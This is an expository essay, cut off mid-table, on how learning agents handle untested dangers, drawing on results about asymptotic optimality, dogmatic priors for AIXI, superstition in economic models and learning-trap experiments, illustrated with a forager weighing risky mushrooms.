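In ergodic decision processes, an agent can do well in the long run simply by following her own prior. The proof comes from Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. A policy is self-optimizing in a class of environments if its average value approaches the best possible value in every one of them. Hutter shows that if any policy at all is self-optimizing in a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy is too. (The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected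 value according to the agent's prior.)

A policy's shortfall in an environment is the amount by which its value falls below the best value there. The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest average shortfall, weighted by the prior. If the true environment has prior weight w, the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in it is at most 1/w times the average shortfall of any rival. If some rival's shortfall vanishes in every environment in the long run, so does this bound. The argument does not apply to the deadly mushrooms, because every rival has an average shortfall of at least 0.07.

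The result has a second condition when the agent discounts the future. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, report that it holds for ergodic decision processes with an unbounded effective horizon, meaning that the agent becomes more and more farsighted with time. Leike explains that exploring an ergodic environment to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps, which become a vanishing fraction of the horizon as it grows.

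The mushroom that may cause a day's illness shows what happens without a growing horizon. At γ = 0.99, the forager breaks even on trying it when the probability that it causes illness is about 0.95. If she starts at 0.96 and γ stays constant, she will never try it. If it is in fact safe, she will lose 0.1 a day for ever, although nothing in her environment can do her lasting harm. If her γ later rises to 0.999, the break-even probability rises to 0.995, and she will try it.

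### Doing as well as possible from here

If no learner can promise low regret in a world with traps, perhaps it can promise something weaker. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed to compare the learner with the best policy from wherever she now stands, instead of the best policy from the beginning. Let h be the history up to time t, V*(h) the highest value that anyone could get from that point on, and V^π(h) the value of continuing with the learner's own policy π. The learner is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in every one of them,

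V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as t → ∞.

She is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over all the steps so far goes to zero. She can meet this weaker standard and still make serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of her time they take up goes to zero.

Suppose the forager has learned that mushrooms are safe but still eats bread on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. She does this only ten times in the first 1,000 days, and her average loss goes to zero, so she satisfies the weak form. But she falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1(1 − γ) on each of those days, and that amount never shrinks, so she does not satisfy the strong form.

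Under both forms, a trapped agent counts as optimal. Once the forager has eaten a deadly mushroom, her policy and the best possible policy are both worth 0, so the difference between them is zero from then on. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that this applies to an agent that leads itself into an inescapable "hell", and think it seems unavoidable for learning algorithms in non-ergodic environments.

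Asymptotic optimality gives a perverse result for the forager. If she eats a mushroom on the first day, she is asymptotically optimal in both environments, because she either discovers good food and keeps eating it or dies. If she always eats bread, she is not asymptotically optimal, because in the safe environment she falls short by 0.1 forever. Yet her worst-case regret is only 0.1 if she always eats bread, compared with 0.5 if she eats a mushroom on the first day.

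The standard is more sensible in environments that allow recovery. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that acts badly until time t and then switches to the best policy loses less and less, as t grows, compared with one that acted well throughout. He proves that, for suitable discount functions, a learner that is asymptotically optimal on average in such an environment also has sublinear regret.

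### Is the strong form possible?

In 2015, Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as "impossible" in a table of proposed standards. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent that achieves it. Both claims have sound proofs, but they concern different kinds of agent.

The theorem by Lattimore and Hutter cited in the table is about the class of all deterministic computable environments, which are those that a computer program could simulate exactly. Their proof uses two abstract actions, which we can illustrate as the forager eating bread for a reward of 0.5 or digging in a barren field for a reward of 0. If she is strongly optimal, then after some day she never again digs for a long unbroken stretch, because digging earns nothing. A stretch is long if it takes up a quarter of her discounted future, which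 is 29 days at γ = 0.99.

A second world is identical to the first up to that day. Afterwards, anyone who digs for 29 days in a row uncovers a seam that yields 1 a day while she keeps digging. If the forager follows the same rule as before, she never digs for that long and never sees a difference between the worlds. She gets at most 0.5, while the best policy is worth at least 0.75. So she is not strongly optimal in the second world, and no rule can be strongly optimal in both.

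The proof depends on the rule being deterministic, because only then is there a definite day after which the long digs stop, which the proof needs to construct the second world. An agent that chooses partly at random can keep exploring forever even as its probability of exploring falls to zero. For example, if it explores on day t with probability 1/t, it will explore on average about 7.5 times in the first 1,000 days and 14.4 times in the first million, and this average total grows without limit.

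Cohen and colleagues built an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. It considers exploratory expeditions of every length, and the more information it expects to gain from an expedition, the more likely it is to take a step on it. Inq draws at random again at each step and never commits to finishing, so a 29-day dig requires 29 separate decisions to dig. This makes long expeditions rare, but it keeps Inq's expected loss small at every moment, whereas if an agent committed to long expeditions, its value would drop sharply each time it began one. Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, with probability 1, in every computable environment, including random ones, provided that its horizon does not keep growing. Leike had noted in 2016 that the earlier impossibility result holds only for deterministic policies.

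### Trying everything

Inq is asymptotically optimal across all computable environments, and some of those are dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter went on to ask what happens to asymptotically optimal agents in dangerous environments. Their answer, roughly, is that an agent like Inq, which explores enough to be asymptotically optimal, will eventually try everything it keeps having the chance to try, including whatever will destroy it.

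The result needs one premise about the true environment, the No Heaven assumption. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the assumption is that no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1, which would mean near-perfect rewards for almost its whole horizon. The premise is needed because an agent that had permanently secured near-perfect rewards would have no reason to keep exploring. The forager's world satisfies it, since she never gets more than 0.6 a day.

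The central step is what the paper calls the "Try Everything" lemma. The lemma applies to any situation that a program could recognise from the history, such as passing the mushrooms in good health, and to any computable course of action and any number of steps m. If the situation recurs infinitely often, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will follow that course for m steps from that situation infinitely often.

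The proof is by contradiction, and it resembles the story about digging.

1. Suppose the agent passes the mushrooms for ever but, with some positive probability, stops eating them after a certain number of times. That number could be zero.

2. Construct a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent eats one more mushroom. From then on, it pays the maximum reward of 1 for ever. A program can simulate this environment, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it.

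3. Whenever the agent stops eating for good, it has the same experiences in both environments. In the second one, a value of 1 is always one mushroom away, while the No Heaven assumption keeps the agent's own value below 1 by a margin that does not vanish.

4. The agent therefore fails to be strongly asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the guarantee.

The same argument rules out stopping after any number of mushrooms, so the agent never stops. Induction on m extends the result from single acts to longer courses of action.

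The agent must eat the mushrooms even if it thinks they are unlikely to lead to paradise, because the guarantee covers every computable environment, however improbable. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. He didn't think it likely that he could fly and never tried, but it troubled him that he might be missing out on something enormous and would never know.

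Known designs behave this way. Leike proved that Thompson sampling has a form of asymptotic optimality. It draws one environment at random from the agent's current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. A forager using it at p = 0.3 would have a 0.7 probability of drawing "safe" each time, and would eat a mushroom if she did. The probability stays at 0.7 until she eats one, so her chance of getting through five draws without eating is only 0.2%.

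Another agent, BayesExp, explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. The forager's expected information from an untried mushroom stays at 0.61 nats, so the threshold must eventually drop below that. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when it believes they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Cohen and colleagues conclude that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all end up destroyed or incapacitated, and that for these three the result does not depend on the No Heaven assumption.

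### Destroyed, or out of reach of destruction

The first theorem follows from the lemma. If the true environment satisfies the No Heaven assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The theorem gets its name, "Curiosity Killed (or Incapacitated) the Strong Cat", from the case where the event is the agent's destruction.

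An event remains accessible if some recognisable situation recurs infinitely often and, from there, some course of action would cause the event within a fixed number of steps with at least a fixed probability ε > 0. By the lemma, the agent follows that course infinitely often. Each time, it avoids the event with probability at most 1 − ε, so the probability that it avoids the event in all of N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero as N grows.

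A mushroom that is certain to kill does so the first time a forager eats it, while smaller risks add up with repetition. If each mushroom has an independent 1% chance of killing the forager, the forager has a 37% chance of surviving 100 of them and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500.

The second theorem, which covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents, is slightly weaker because it replaces "accessible" with "regularly accessible". This means that the dangerous opportunity must come up in a positive fraction of all time steps. A danger that the agent meets only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on recurs for ever but not regularly, so the theorem does not apply to it.

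The "inaccessible" outcome would be worse for some events than for others. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible to it. They grant that the word would not suit a chess program, which never could destroy itself. But they argue that a person or an autopilot that lost every means of destroying itself would also lose a huge amount of ability, and they point out that mental hospitals have to treat even pens as dangerous.

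That is plausible for destruction by any means, but a particular danger can become inaccessible harmlessly. Someone might clear the mushrooms from the path, or the risk might fade with practice. If the forager's first mushroom carried a 1% risk of poisoning and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, she could eat them forever and still have a 98% chance of never being poisoned. The risk would eventually fall below any fixed ε, so the theorem would count poisoning as inaccessible, even though she would have lost no abilities.

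"With probability 1" also doesn't specify how long destruction takes. For example, an agent might perform an act with a 1% risk of death on day t with probability 1/t. This schedule is too simple to be asymptotically optimal in every environment, but it shows how slowly the risk can build up. The agent is certain to die eventually, but it has an 87% chance of surviving the first million days, and its chance of survival falls to one half only after about 10³⁰ days. The theorems imply nothing definite about the risk to an agent with a limited life, because asymptotic optimality doesn't constrain behavior over any finite period.

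### Agents that escape the theorems

Neither theorem applies to an agent that is not asymptotically optimal, such as the forager who settles on bread at p = 0.3. A Bayes-optimal agent may also stop exploring in far more complicated environments, once it expects to lose more than it would gain by exploring further. Cohen and colleagues say that this "seems like reasonable behavior" given their result, but such an agent has no guarantee of discovering a better life if there is one.

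Leike's thesis states the choice in a sentence suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." The 2020 theorems make this precise, and they are at least as much a reason to doubt the standard as to doubt the agents that meet it. Asymptotic optimality is a poor guide to what anyone should do, because it classes a dead forager as optimal and a living one as a failure.

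An agent could also avoid this problem by knowing more at the outset. The lemma depends on the guarantee covering every computable environment, including one in which the next mushroom opens the way to paradise. Ruling out paradise would not be enough for the forager, because an asymptotically optimal agent still has to eat the mushrooms if the guarantee covers an ordinary world in which they are safe and yield 0.6. She wanted to learn whether the dangerous act is worth doing, but she would need to know in advance that it is not. Kosoy holds that no learner can overcome the problem of traps without prior knowledge of the environment. Her agents, and those of Cohen and colleagues, get this knowledge from a mentor, an outside adviser who can choose actions for them.

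## Why does an untested warning keep its probability?

The forager who gives the mushrooms a 0.3 probability of being deadly, and so eats only bread, will still give them 0.3 after thirty years, however well she reasons. Under Bayes' rule, a probability changes only in response to evidence, and eating bread gives her no evidence about the mushrooms.

### Odds that never move

Let D be the hypothesis that the mushrooms are deadly, S the hypothesis that they are safe, and e whatever she observes. Dividing Bayes' rule for D by Bayes' rule for S gives

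P(D | e)/P(S | e) = [P(D)/P(S)] × [P(e | D)/P(e | S)].

She starts with odds of 3 to 7. Both hypotheses predict that bread will be worth 0.5 tomorrow, so the last ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 7. They are still 3 to 7 after ten thousand days of bread, because each day multiplies them by 1. The same is true of any two hypotheses that differ only about actions the agent avoids.

Someone who ate the mushrooms would learn quickly. Suppose the warning is that one mushroom in ten kills. A person who starts with a probability of 0.3 that the warning is true, then eats 20 mushrooms and survives, should multiply the odds by 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, which lowers that probability to about 0.05.

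Living on bread can still rule out some versions of a warning. Suppose the forager gives 0.27 to the mushrooms being deadly for a reason unrelated to the wheat, 0.63 to their being safe, and 0.10 to a blight that has made them deadly and will spoil the wheat within a month. Her total probability for deadly mushrooms is 0.37. After a month of good bread, she can rule out the blight, and the total falls to 0.27/0.90 = 0.30. It stays there however long she lives on bread, because the bread would be good whether or not the remaining version of the warning is true.

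### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter turned this into a theorem about AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts with a universal prior, which gives every computable environment some positive probability, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. It predicts by averaging the predictions of all those environments, weighted by their probabilities. This average is called a universal mixture, written ξ.

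Leike and Hutter construct a universal mixture, ξ′, for any computable policy π, however pointless, and any small number ε. Under ξ′, π's next action is the only optimal one as long as the agent has followed π so far and expects a value above ε from continuing to follow it.

1. Define an environment ν that produces the same observations and rewards as ξ, with the same probabilities, for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν pays a reward of 0 at that step and for ever after.

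2. Mix the two in the ratio 1 to ε by setting ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. Every computable environment still has positive weight in ξ′, because it has positive weight in ξ.

3. Suppose the agent has followed π up to now. ν and ξ gave its history the same probability, so their weights are still in the ratio 1 to ε. The posterior probability of ν is therefore 1/(1 + ε), exactly what it was at the start.

4. Compare the next actions. Following π is worth at least what ξ predicts for it, which is more than ε by assumption. Any other action is worth 0 in ν. In ξ it is worth at most 1, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Its expected value is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

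At ε = 0.01, the agent gives the warning a probability of about 99% and never lowers it. Departing from π is worth at most 0.0099, so the agent follows π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. The agent gives a positive probability to the possibility that some other action would bring a reward of 1 forever in the true environment, but it never tries that action to find out.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because the threatened "hell" makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology. They also prove that for any computable policy and any margin, however small, some universal prior keeps AIXI's value from the start within that margin of the policy's value in every environment. In the proof, the agent has to follow the policy only until later rewards carry negligible weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards after the first 459 steps carry less than 1% of the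 total weight, so an agent that follows the policy for that long comes within 0.01 of the policy's value.

A bad prior does much less harm to an observer who only watches. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, on which AIXI builds, predicts the next symbol in a sequence. If a computer program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Measuring length in a different programming language changes that limit only by a constant. The observer sees the next symbol whatever she predicted, so she can learn from each mistake. AIXI sees only the results of its own actions, and Leike and Hutter conclude that no similar guarantee can hold for it.

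One suggested remedy is to add an exploration component to AIXI. This makes the agent test the warning, but it also exposes the agent to the risk that Cohen and colleagues described for agents that keep exploring in a dangerous world.

### How strong must the warning be?

The theorem uses a weight close to 1 because the warning has to protect almost any policy, including very poor ones. A much weaker warning is enough to protect a good status quo.

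Let q be the probability that any departure from the status quo leads to a reward of 0 for ever. With probability 1 − q it leads to something else, which can't be worth more than 1. The departure is therefore worth at most

q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q.

If the status quo is worth more than 1 − q, the agent stays with it. If the warning and the agent's other hypotheses predict the same results from the status quo, q never changes, so the agent stays for as long as the status quo remains worth more than 1 − q.

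| Value of the status quo | Weight on permanent zero reward that blocks every test |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | more than 0.1 |
| 0.5 | more than 0.5 |
| 0.1 | more than 0.9 |
| 0.01 | more than 0.99 |

These weights are large enough to deter the untried act however attractive it is. A smaller weight is enough when the act's best outcome is worth less than 1. The forager's mushrooms are worth at most 0.6, so she keeps eating bread whenever the warning's probability is above her break-even value of 1/6.

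### Ways out

An agent may still test a warning whose probability hasn't changed if the status quo gets worse. To the forager at p = 0.3, a mushroom is worth 0.42. If the harvest fails and bread falls from 0.5 to 0.4 a day, she should eat a mushroom, even though she thinks it is as dangerous as before. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI breaks out of the dogmatic prior only when it expects very little from obeying, because it then has little to lose.

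Whether an untested warning keeps its probability depends on what the agent learns about its own policy, which AIXI learns well. Leike and Hutter cite Hutter's earlier proof of on-policy learning, meaning that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions correctly, though not in general the value of actions it doesn't take. Hypotheses that predict the agent's actual experience badly lose weight to the true one. Those that survive agree with the true hypothesis about that experience but may disagree with it about everything else.

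On-policy learning can therefore free the agent from a worthless policy but not from a mediocre one. Suppose a dogmatic prior guarantees that the forager will dig in a barren field as long as she expects digging to yield more than ε = 0.01. Once she learns that digging yields nothing, her expectation will fall below 0.01 and the prior will no longer guarantee that she keeps digging. If digging yielded a steady 0.02 a day, she could learn that figure perfectly and go on digging for life. Her accurate forecasts about digging would not be evidence that she was right about the mushrooms.

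Shortsightedness can also lead an agent to test the warning, but only when the harm comes later than the benefit. Suppose a deadly mushroom is as good as a safe one on the day it is eaten, worth 0.6, and kills overnight. At p = 0.3, eating a mushroom is worth 0.6 − 0.18γ. An agent with a horizon of one step has γ = 0, so she values the mushroom at 0.6 and eats it. Any forager with γ below about 0.56 would do the same. Shortsightedness makes no difference in Leike and Hutter's construction, because the reward drops to 0 on the same step that the agent disobeys.

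### An agent that stops exploring

An untested warning can also keep its probability when no action does lasting harm. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives either 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action always giving 0 and divides the other half among the possible starting steps, with 1/4 on step 0, 1/12 on step 1, 1/24 on step 2 and so on. The discount factor is 0.9.

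If the agent never tries the uncertain action, it gets 0.5. It could instead try the action once, at step 0, and return to the familiar action for good if it gets nothing. With probability 1/4, it will earn 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and earns 0.5 from then on, which is worth 0.45. The plan is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore.

Suppose the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets no reward. That rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Even if one more try were certain to succeed unless the action never gives a reward, it would be worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. The familiar action is worth 0.5, so the agent never tries again.

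The agent may be making a mistake, because if the action starts to pay at step 200, it will miss half the available reward from then on. It started with odds of about 40,600 to 1 that the action never pays, rather than that it pays from step 200. The failed try at step 100 didn't change those odds, because both hypotheses predicted it. Taking the familiar action for the rest of its life won't change them either.

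This agent risks only forgone reward by exploring. A failed try forgoes 0.05 on the normalised scale, and the next step offers the same two actions. Patience therefore helps, as it did with the mushroom that caused a day's illness. A more patient agent explores for longer, though it too eventually has no reason to continue. At γ = 0.9, another try can be worthwhile only if the probability that the action will ever produce a reward is above 1/11. The threshold falls to 1/101 at γ = 0.99 and to 1/1,001 at γ = 0.999. After a failed try at step t, that probability is 1/(t + 3), so a failure at step 9 is enough to stop the first agent, a failure at step 99 is enough to stop the second, and a failure at step 999 is enough to stop the third.

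### Shops that settle on the wrong price

Economists had found this kind of permanent error long before. In 1974, Michael Rothschild applied a two-armed bandit, the standard model of a repeated choice between two uncertain options, to a shop choosing between two prices. The shop doesn't know how likely a customer is to buy at either price, but each sale or refusal is evidence about the price it is charging. Rothschild showed that a shop that maximises its expected discounted profit may permanently settle on the less profitable price, and that identical shops can settle on different prices.

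Bad luck can create a lasting false warning even without a dogmatic prior. If six customers in ten would buy at the better price, there is a 1% chance that the first five will all refuse. A shop that then switches to the other price, and finds that it sells well enough to keep, gets no more evidence about the price it gave up.

### The river and the lightning

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, asked which false beliefs can survive among people who are rational, patient and willing to experiment. Their example is the second law of the Code of Hammurabi, under which a man accused of a crime leaps into the river. If he drowns, his accuser takes his house. If he escapes unhurt, the accuser is put to death and the accused takes the accuser's house.

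The law seems to rest on a belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. People who believe that might also be taught that lightning strikes criminals dead, which would let a ruler do without trials. *Superstition and Rational Learning* explains why the belief about the river should last longer. Young people who have heard about the lightning will commit a few crimes to see what happens. They will find that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else, and people will stop believing it.

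The belief about the river is harder to test. In the model, a suspect decides whether to commit a crime. If he does, an accuser either names him or falsely accuses someone else, and the person named goes into the river. If that person survives, the accuser receives the penalty. Suppose the crime is worth 2 to the suspect, a false accusation is worth 2 to the accuser, the penalty is worth −10, and half of those who enter the river drown, guilty or not.

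A suspect who expects a truthful accusation expects 2 − 5 = −3 from the crime, so he does not commit it. A truthful accuser expects −5, because half the guilty survive. A false accusation would actually be better for her, at 2 − 5 = −3, but she believes that the innocent never drown, so she expects 2 − 10 = −8 from it and tells the truth. Her false belief therefore deters crime by keeping accusations truthful.

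She could discover her mistake by making a false accusation, but she can accuse someone only after a crime, and crimes are rare. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% probability that the river drowns people regardless of guilt and, to simplify, that one false accusation would settle the matter. Her expected loss from trying it is 0.99 × 3, or about 3. If she is wrong about the river, she gains 2 on this accusation and on every later one. With one accusation a day and a daily discount factor of 0.999, those gains add up to 2,000, and 1% of that is 20, so she should experiment. With one accusation every thousand days, the gains add up to about 3.2, and 1% of that is 0.03, so the information is worth almost nothing to her even though her beliefs and patience are the same.

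### How far from ordinary life is the error?

Fudenberg and Levine describe the difference in terms of the equilibrium path, the sequence of moves that people actually make. If nobody on that path commits crimes, the consequence of a crime is one step off it. The consequence of a false accusation is two steps off, because somebody must first commit a crime and the accuser must then lie. Patient people have reason to investigate what lies one step off the path, since they can take that step whenever they like, but they may never investigate what lies two steps off.

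*Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* distinguishes passive learning, which is observing the consequences of what we do, from active learning, which requires experiments. People who learn only passively can reach a self-confirming equilibrium, in which everyone acts sensibly given their beliefs, and their beliefs are right about everything they see. In a Nash equilibrium, each person's choice must also be the best response to how the others would really act. Fudenberg and Levine showed that when people live long and become very patient, their behaviour settles into a Nash equilibrium. They later showed that even very patient people can keep false beliefs about events further removed from what people actually do.

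Another of their examples involves no punishment. Three players move in turn, and each can stop the game or pass. A player who stops it gets 1 and the others get nothing, but if all three pass, each gets 2. The third player would pass, but the second wrongly expects him to stop, so she would stop the game herself. The first player, who correctly expects this, stops it at once, and all three miss the payoff of 2. The second player therefore hardly ever gets a turn and has little reason to test her belief about the third.

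None of these people starts out certain. Fudenberg and Levine assume "non-doctrinaire" priors, which let a player be very confident but not rule out any mixture of behaviour by the others. The accuser resembles AIXI with a dogmatic prior, which also gives the truth some probability but never acts on it. The result doesn't hold for every prior. Fudenberg and Levine prove that some non-doctrinaire priors sustain the false belief, and only in a restricted class of games. They also acknowledge that a criminal might act as the accuser himself and make accusations as often as he liked.

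The belief about lightning collapses only if players survive the penalty. In the model, a player who suffers it plays again in the next period, so a crime committed out of curiosity leads to at most one bad period, and a patient enough player will find it worthwhile. Real lightning can kill, and a young man who fears it faces the forager's problem. If he gives the warning a probability above his break-even value, no amount of patience will lead him to test it. He wouldn't learn from a bolder neighbour either, since players in the model learn only from games in which they took part. A superstition one step off the path can therefore survive if the feared punishment is fatal.

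### Avoidance in the laboratory

Psychologists call the everyday version of this problem the "hot stove effect". One bad experience leads someone to avoid a thing that is usually good, so she never finds out that it is good. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, give the example of a person who goes to a good lecture series for the first time, happens to hear a boring talk and never returns. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because someone who hears the one good talk in a dull series will go back and learn that the other talks are dull.

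Psychologists call this kind of stable false belief a learning trap. Unlike the traps in decision processes, it is a state of belief, and the person can leave it at any time by trying what she avoids.

Rich and Gureckis tested whether people would fall into a learning trap even when outcomes didn't depend on chance. They recruited 101 people online to play beekeepers. The 16 varieties of bee differed in their legs, wings, antennae and body markings. A bee was dangerous only if it had a particular combination of two of these features, such as spots and antennae, so 4 of the 16 varieties were dangerous. Harvesting honey from a friendly bee added 2 cents to the player's bonus, harvesting from a dangerous one cost 10 cents, and avoiding a bee left the bonus unchanged. Each player made 64 choices with feedback and then took a test without feedback.

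One group of players learned whether a bee was dangerous only by harvesting from it. The other group also learned this about the bees they avoided.

If only spotted bees with antennae are dangerous, a player who avoids every spotted bee will never get stung, but she will also never learn that half the bees she avoids are friendly. She will earn 16 cents in each round of the 16 varieties, while someone who knows the full rule will earn 24.

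Many players in the first group behaved roughly this way. By the end of the learning phase, both groups rarely harvested from dangerous bees, but the first group also avoided more of the friendly ones. In the test, the first group chose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the group with full feedback. The better of the two one-feature rules matched their choices on 83% of trials, compared with 74% for the other group. On average, they thought 35.8% of the bees were dangerous, compared with 28.2% for the other group, a marginally significant difference. The true figure was 25%. The groups did not differ significantly in average points, partly because a few players with full feedback harvested from nearly every bee.

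The first group harvested more than the other group in the first quarter of the learning phase, so they did not simply lack curiosity. Rich and Gureckis think the cause is selective attention. A player who has been stung by a few spotted bees starts to look only at the spots, and then avoids bees that have never harmed her. In a computer simulation of this process, players who got feedback only when they harvested kept the false belief. The belief did not develop in simulated players who got the same amount of feedback spread over the bees at random, which suggests that the harm came from which bees the players stopped learning about rather than from how little they learned.

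*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) reports further experiments in which people kept falling into this trap despite several measures meant to prevent it. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024), which repeated the task with a second learning phase, reports that about 20% of participants learned the full rule and about 45% settled on a one-feature rule. In one of its experiments, 19 people who had settled on a one-feature rule did another 64 trials alone, and none learned the full rule.

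Another 25 people with a one-feature rule could see the choices, but not the earnings, of a computer partner that followed the full rule and kept harvesting from friendly bees they avoided. About a third of them learned the full rule. A partner stuck on the other one-feature rule also harvested from friendly bees that people avoided. Seeing its choices helped only a couple of the 24 people who had this partner, which was not a significant improvement. Most people who saw a partner's choices went on avoiding the same bees, even though those choices contained the evidence they were missing. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025), in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, trace much of the difficulty to working out what rule a partner is following.

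## When is refusing to test reasonable, and when is it superstition?

At p = 0.3 the forager is right to leave the mushrooms alone, and nothing she sees while living on bread will change her mind. Likewise, someone who thinks that walking under a ladder brings ruin could be sensible, given that belief, to avoid doing it, and would then never find out if the belief was wrong.

*Superstition and Rational Learning* defines a superstition as a belief that is objectively false. An economist who has written down the true model can apply this definition, but the forager can't, because she can't find out whether her belief is false. She needs a way to judge her refusal by her reasons for it.

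### Four premises

The case for refusing runs as follows.

1. Of all the things she does in ordinary life, only eating a mushroom would show whether the warning is true.
2. If the warning is true, eating one ends all her later gains.
3. The probability of the warning is above the break-even probability, which for her is 1/6.
4. Any safer way of finding out costs more than it is worth.

She should therefore refuse the risky test, because the second and third premises make it worth less than bread (0.42 against 0.5). The other two premises rule out any better way to learn.

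The fourth premise can be made precise. At p = 0.3, a safe and fully reliable report is worth 0.07 to her. Suppose she can get one by walking for some days to see a botanist, and she receives a reward of 0 on each day of the journey. At γ = 0.99, she should go if the journey takes 13 days or fewer, and otherwise stay at home.

Refusing leaves p at 0.3, so the premises that support refusing at one breakfast will also support refusing on every later day, unless something else changes.

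However, other people may break the rule. Fudenberg and Levine consider experiments made by accident or on a whim rather than out of rational curiosity. If these experiments put people in every situation a steady fraction of the time, superstitions cannot last in the long run, though a false belief can survive if the experiments are rare enough. The age of a taboo, such as a village's 500-year avoidance of a mushroom, is therefore evidence for it only if people have sometimes broken it and others saw what happened.

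### Would this protect any taboo?

The argument for refusing to test would also justify never climbing a ladder. Anyone who gives ruin a high enough probability can satisfy the argument's premises and refuse for life, as an agent with a dogmatic prior does.

Two further results from Leike and Hutter show that consistency rules out little. For an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy is uniquely optimal under some universal prior. Every policy is also Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A critic therefore can't condemn a taboo on the grounds that another policy dominates it.

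But the argument for refusal applies only if the third premise is true, and it gives the forager no reason to believe that premise. Her refusal can be consistent with her prior even if nothing supports that prior.

Evidence supports a warning if it is more likely to turn up when the warning is true than when it is false. Suppose one unfamiliar mushroom in twenty is deadly, so she starts with odds of 1 to 19. Her break-even odds are 1 to 5, so she should eat unless she has evidence at least 3.8 times as likely if the mushrooms are deadly as if they are safe. If a neighbour warns people off nine in ten deadly kinds and one in ten safe kinds, a warning is nine times as likely if the mushrooms are deadly. It raises the probability that they are deadly to 0.32, which is enough reason to refuse. A warning from a neighbour who warns people off every unfamiliar mushroom leaves the probability at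 0.05, because it is equally likely either way, and gives her no reason to refuse even if it is more frightening.

The figure of one in twenty is a starting point too, but it came from other mushrooms and would have been different if more of them had been deadly. The belief about ladders is not based on any such record. For an act unlike anything anyone has tried, there may be no relevant record, and then neither refusing nor testing has much support.

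### A warning against holding back

Cohen and colleagues prove that some agents must try everything. In their proof, they imagine a paradise that one more trial would lead to. We can just as easily imagine a disaster that only a trial would prevent. Suppose the forager hears that a plague has reached the valley, that the mushrooms cure it, and that anyone who doesn't eat one today will get a reward of 0 from today on. Let q be the probability that this mirror-image warning is true. She thinks at most one of the two warnings is true, and that mushrooms are worth 0.6 a day unless they are deadly.

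Eating is then worth 0.6(1 − p), and refusing is worth 0.5(1 − q).

| Mushrooms deadly (p) | Refusal deadly (q) | Value of eating | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

When the two warnings are equally probable, they cancel out, and she should eat because mushrooms are the better food. But the mirror image can make the two acts equally good even if it is less probable than the original. At p = 0.3, a probability of 0.16 is enough.

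So she has to ask whether there is any evidence for the plague. If she has a record of poisonings but only a story about the plague, q may be far too small to matter. The taboo about ladders doesn't have this kind of support, because the evidence that ladders bring ruin is no better than the evidence that avoiding them does.

What she learns by refusing also differs between the original warning and its mirror image. Under the mirror image, she should refuse at q = 0.1, and refusing is a risky test of the plague story. If she is well tomorrow, she can rule that story out, and the probability that the mushrooms are deadly rises to 0.3/0.9, or one third.

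Doing nothing also provides evidence about a slower danger, but more gradually. If the plague killed 1% of the people without mushrooms each day, a year of good health on bread would lower q from 0.3 to about 0.01. People can therefore test a warning against inaction by doing nothing, unless the predicted disaster would come only when it is too late to act, as with a threat of punishment after death.

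### When the stakes grow without limit

So far, the forager has risked only her own bread. Suppose instead that the mushrooms might release spores that kill other people. The break-even probability is still g/(g + L), where g is the possible gain and L is the possible loss.

| Gain | Loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| 0.1 | 100 | about 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | about one in ten million |

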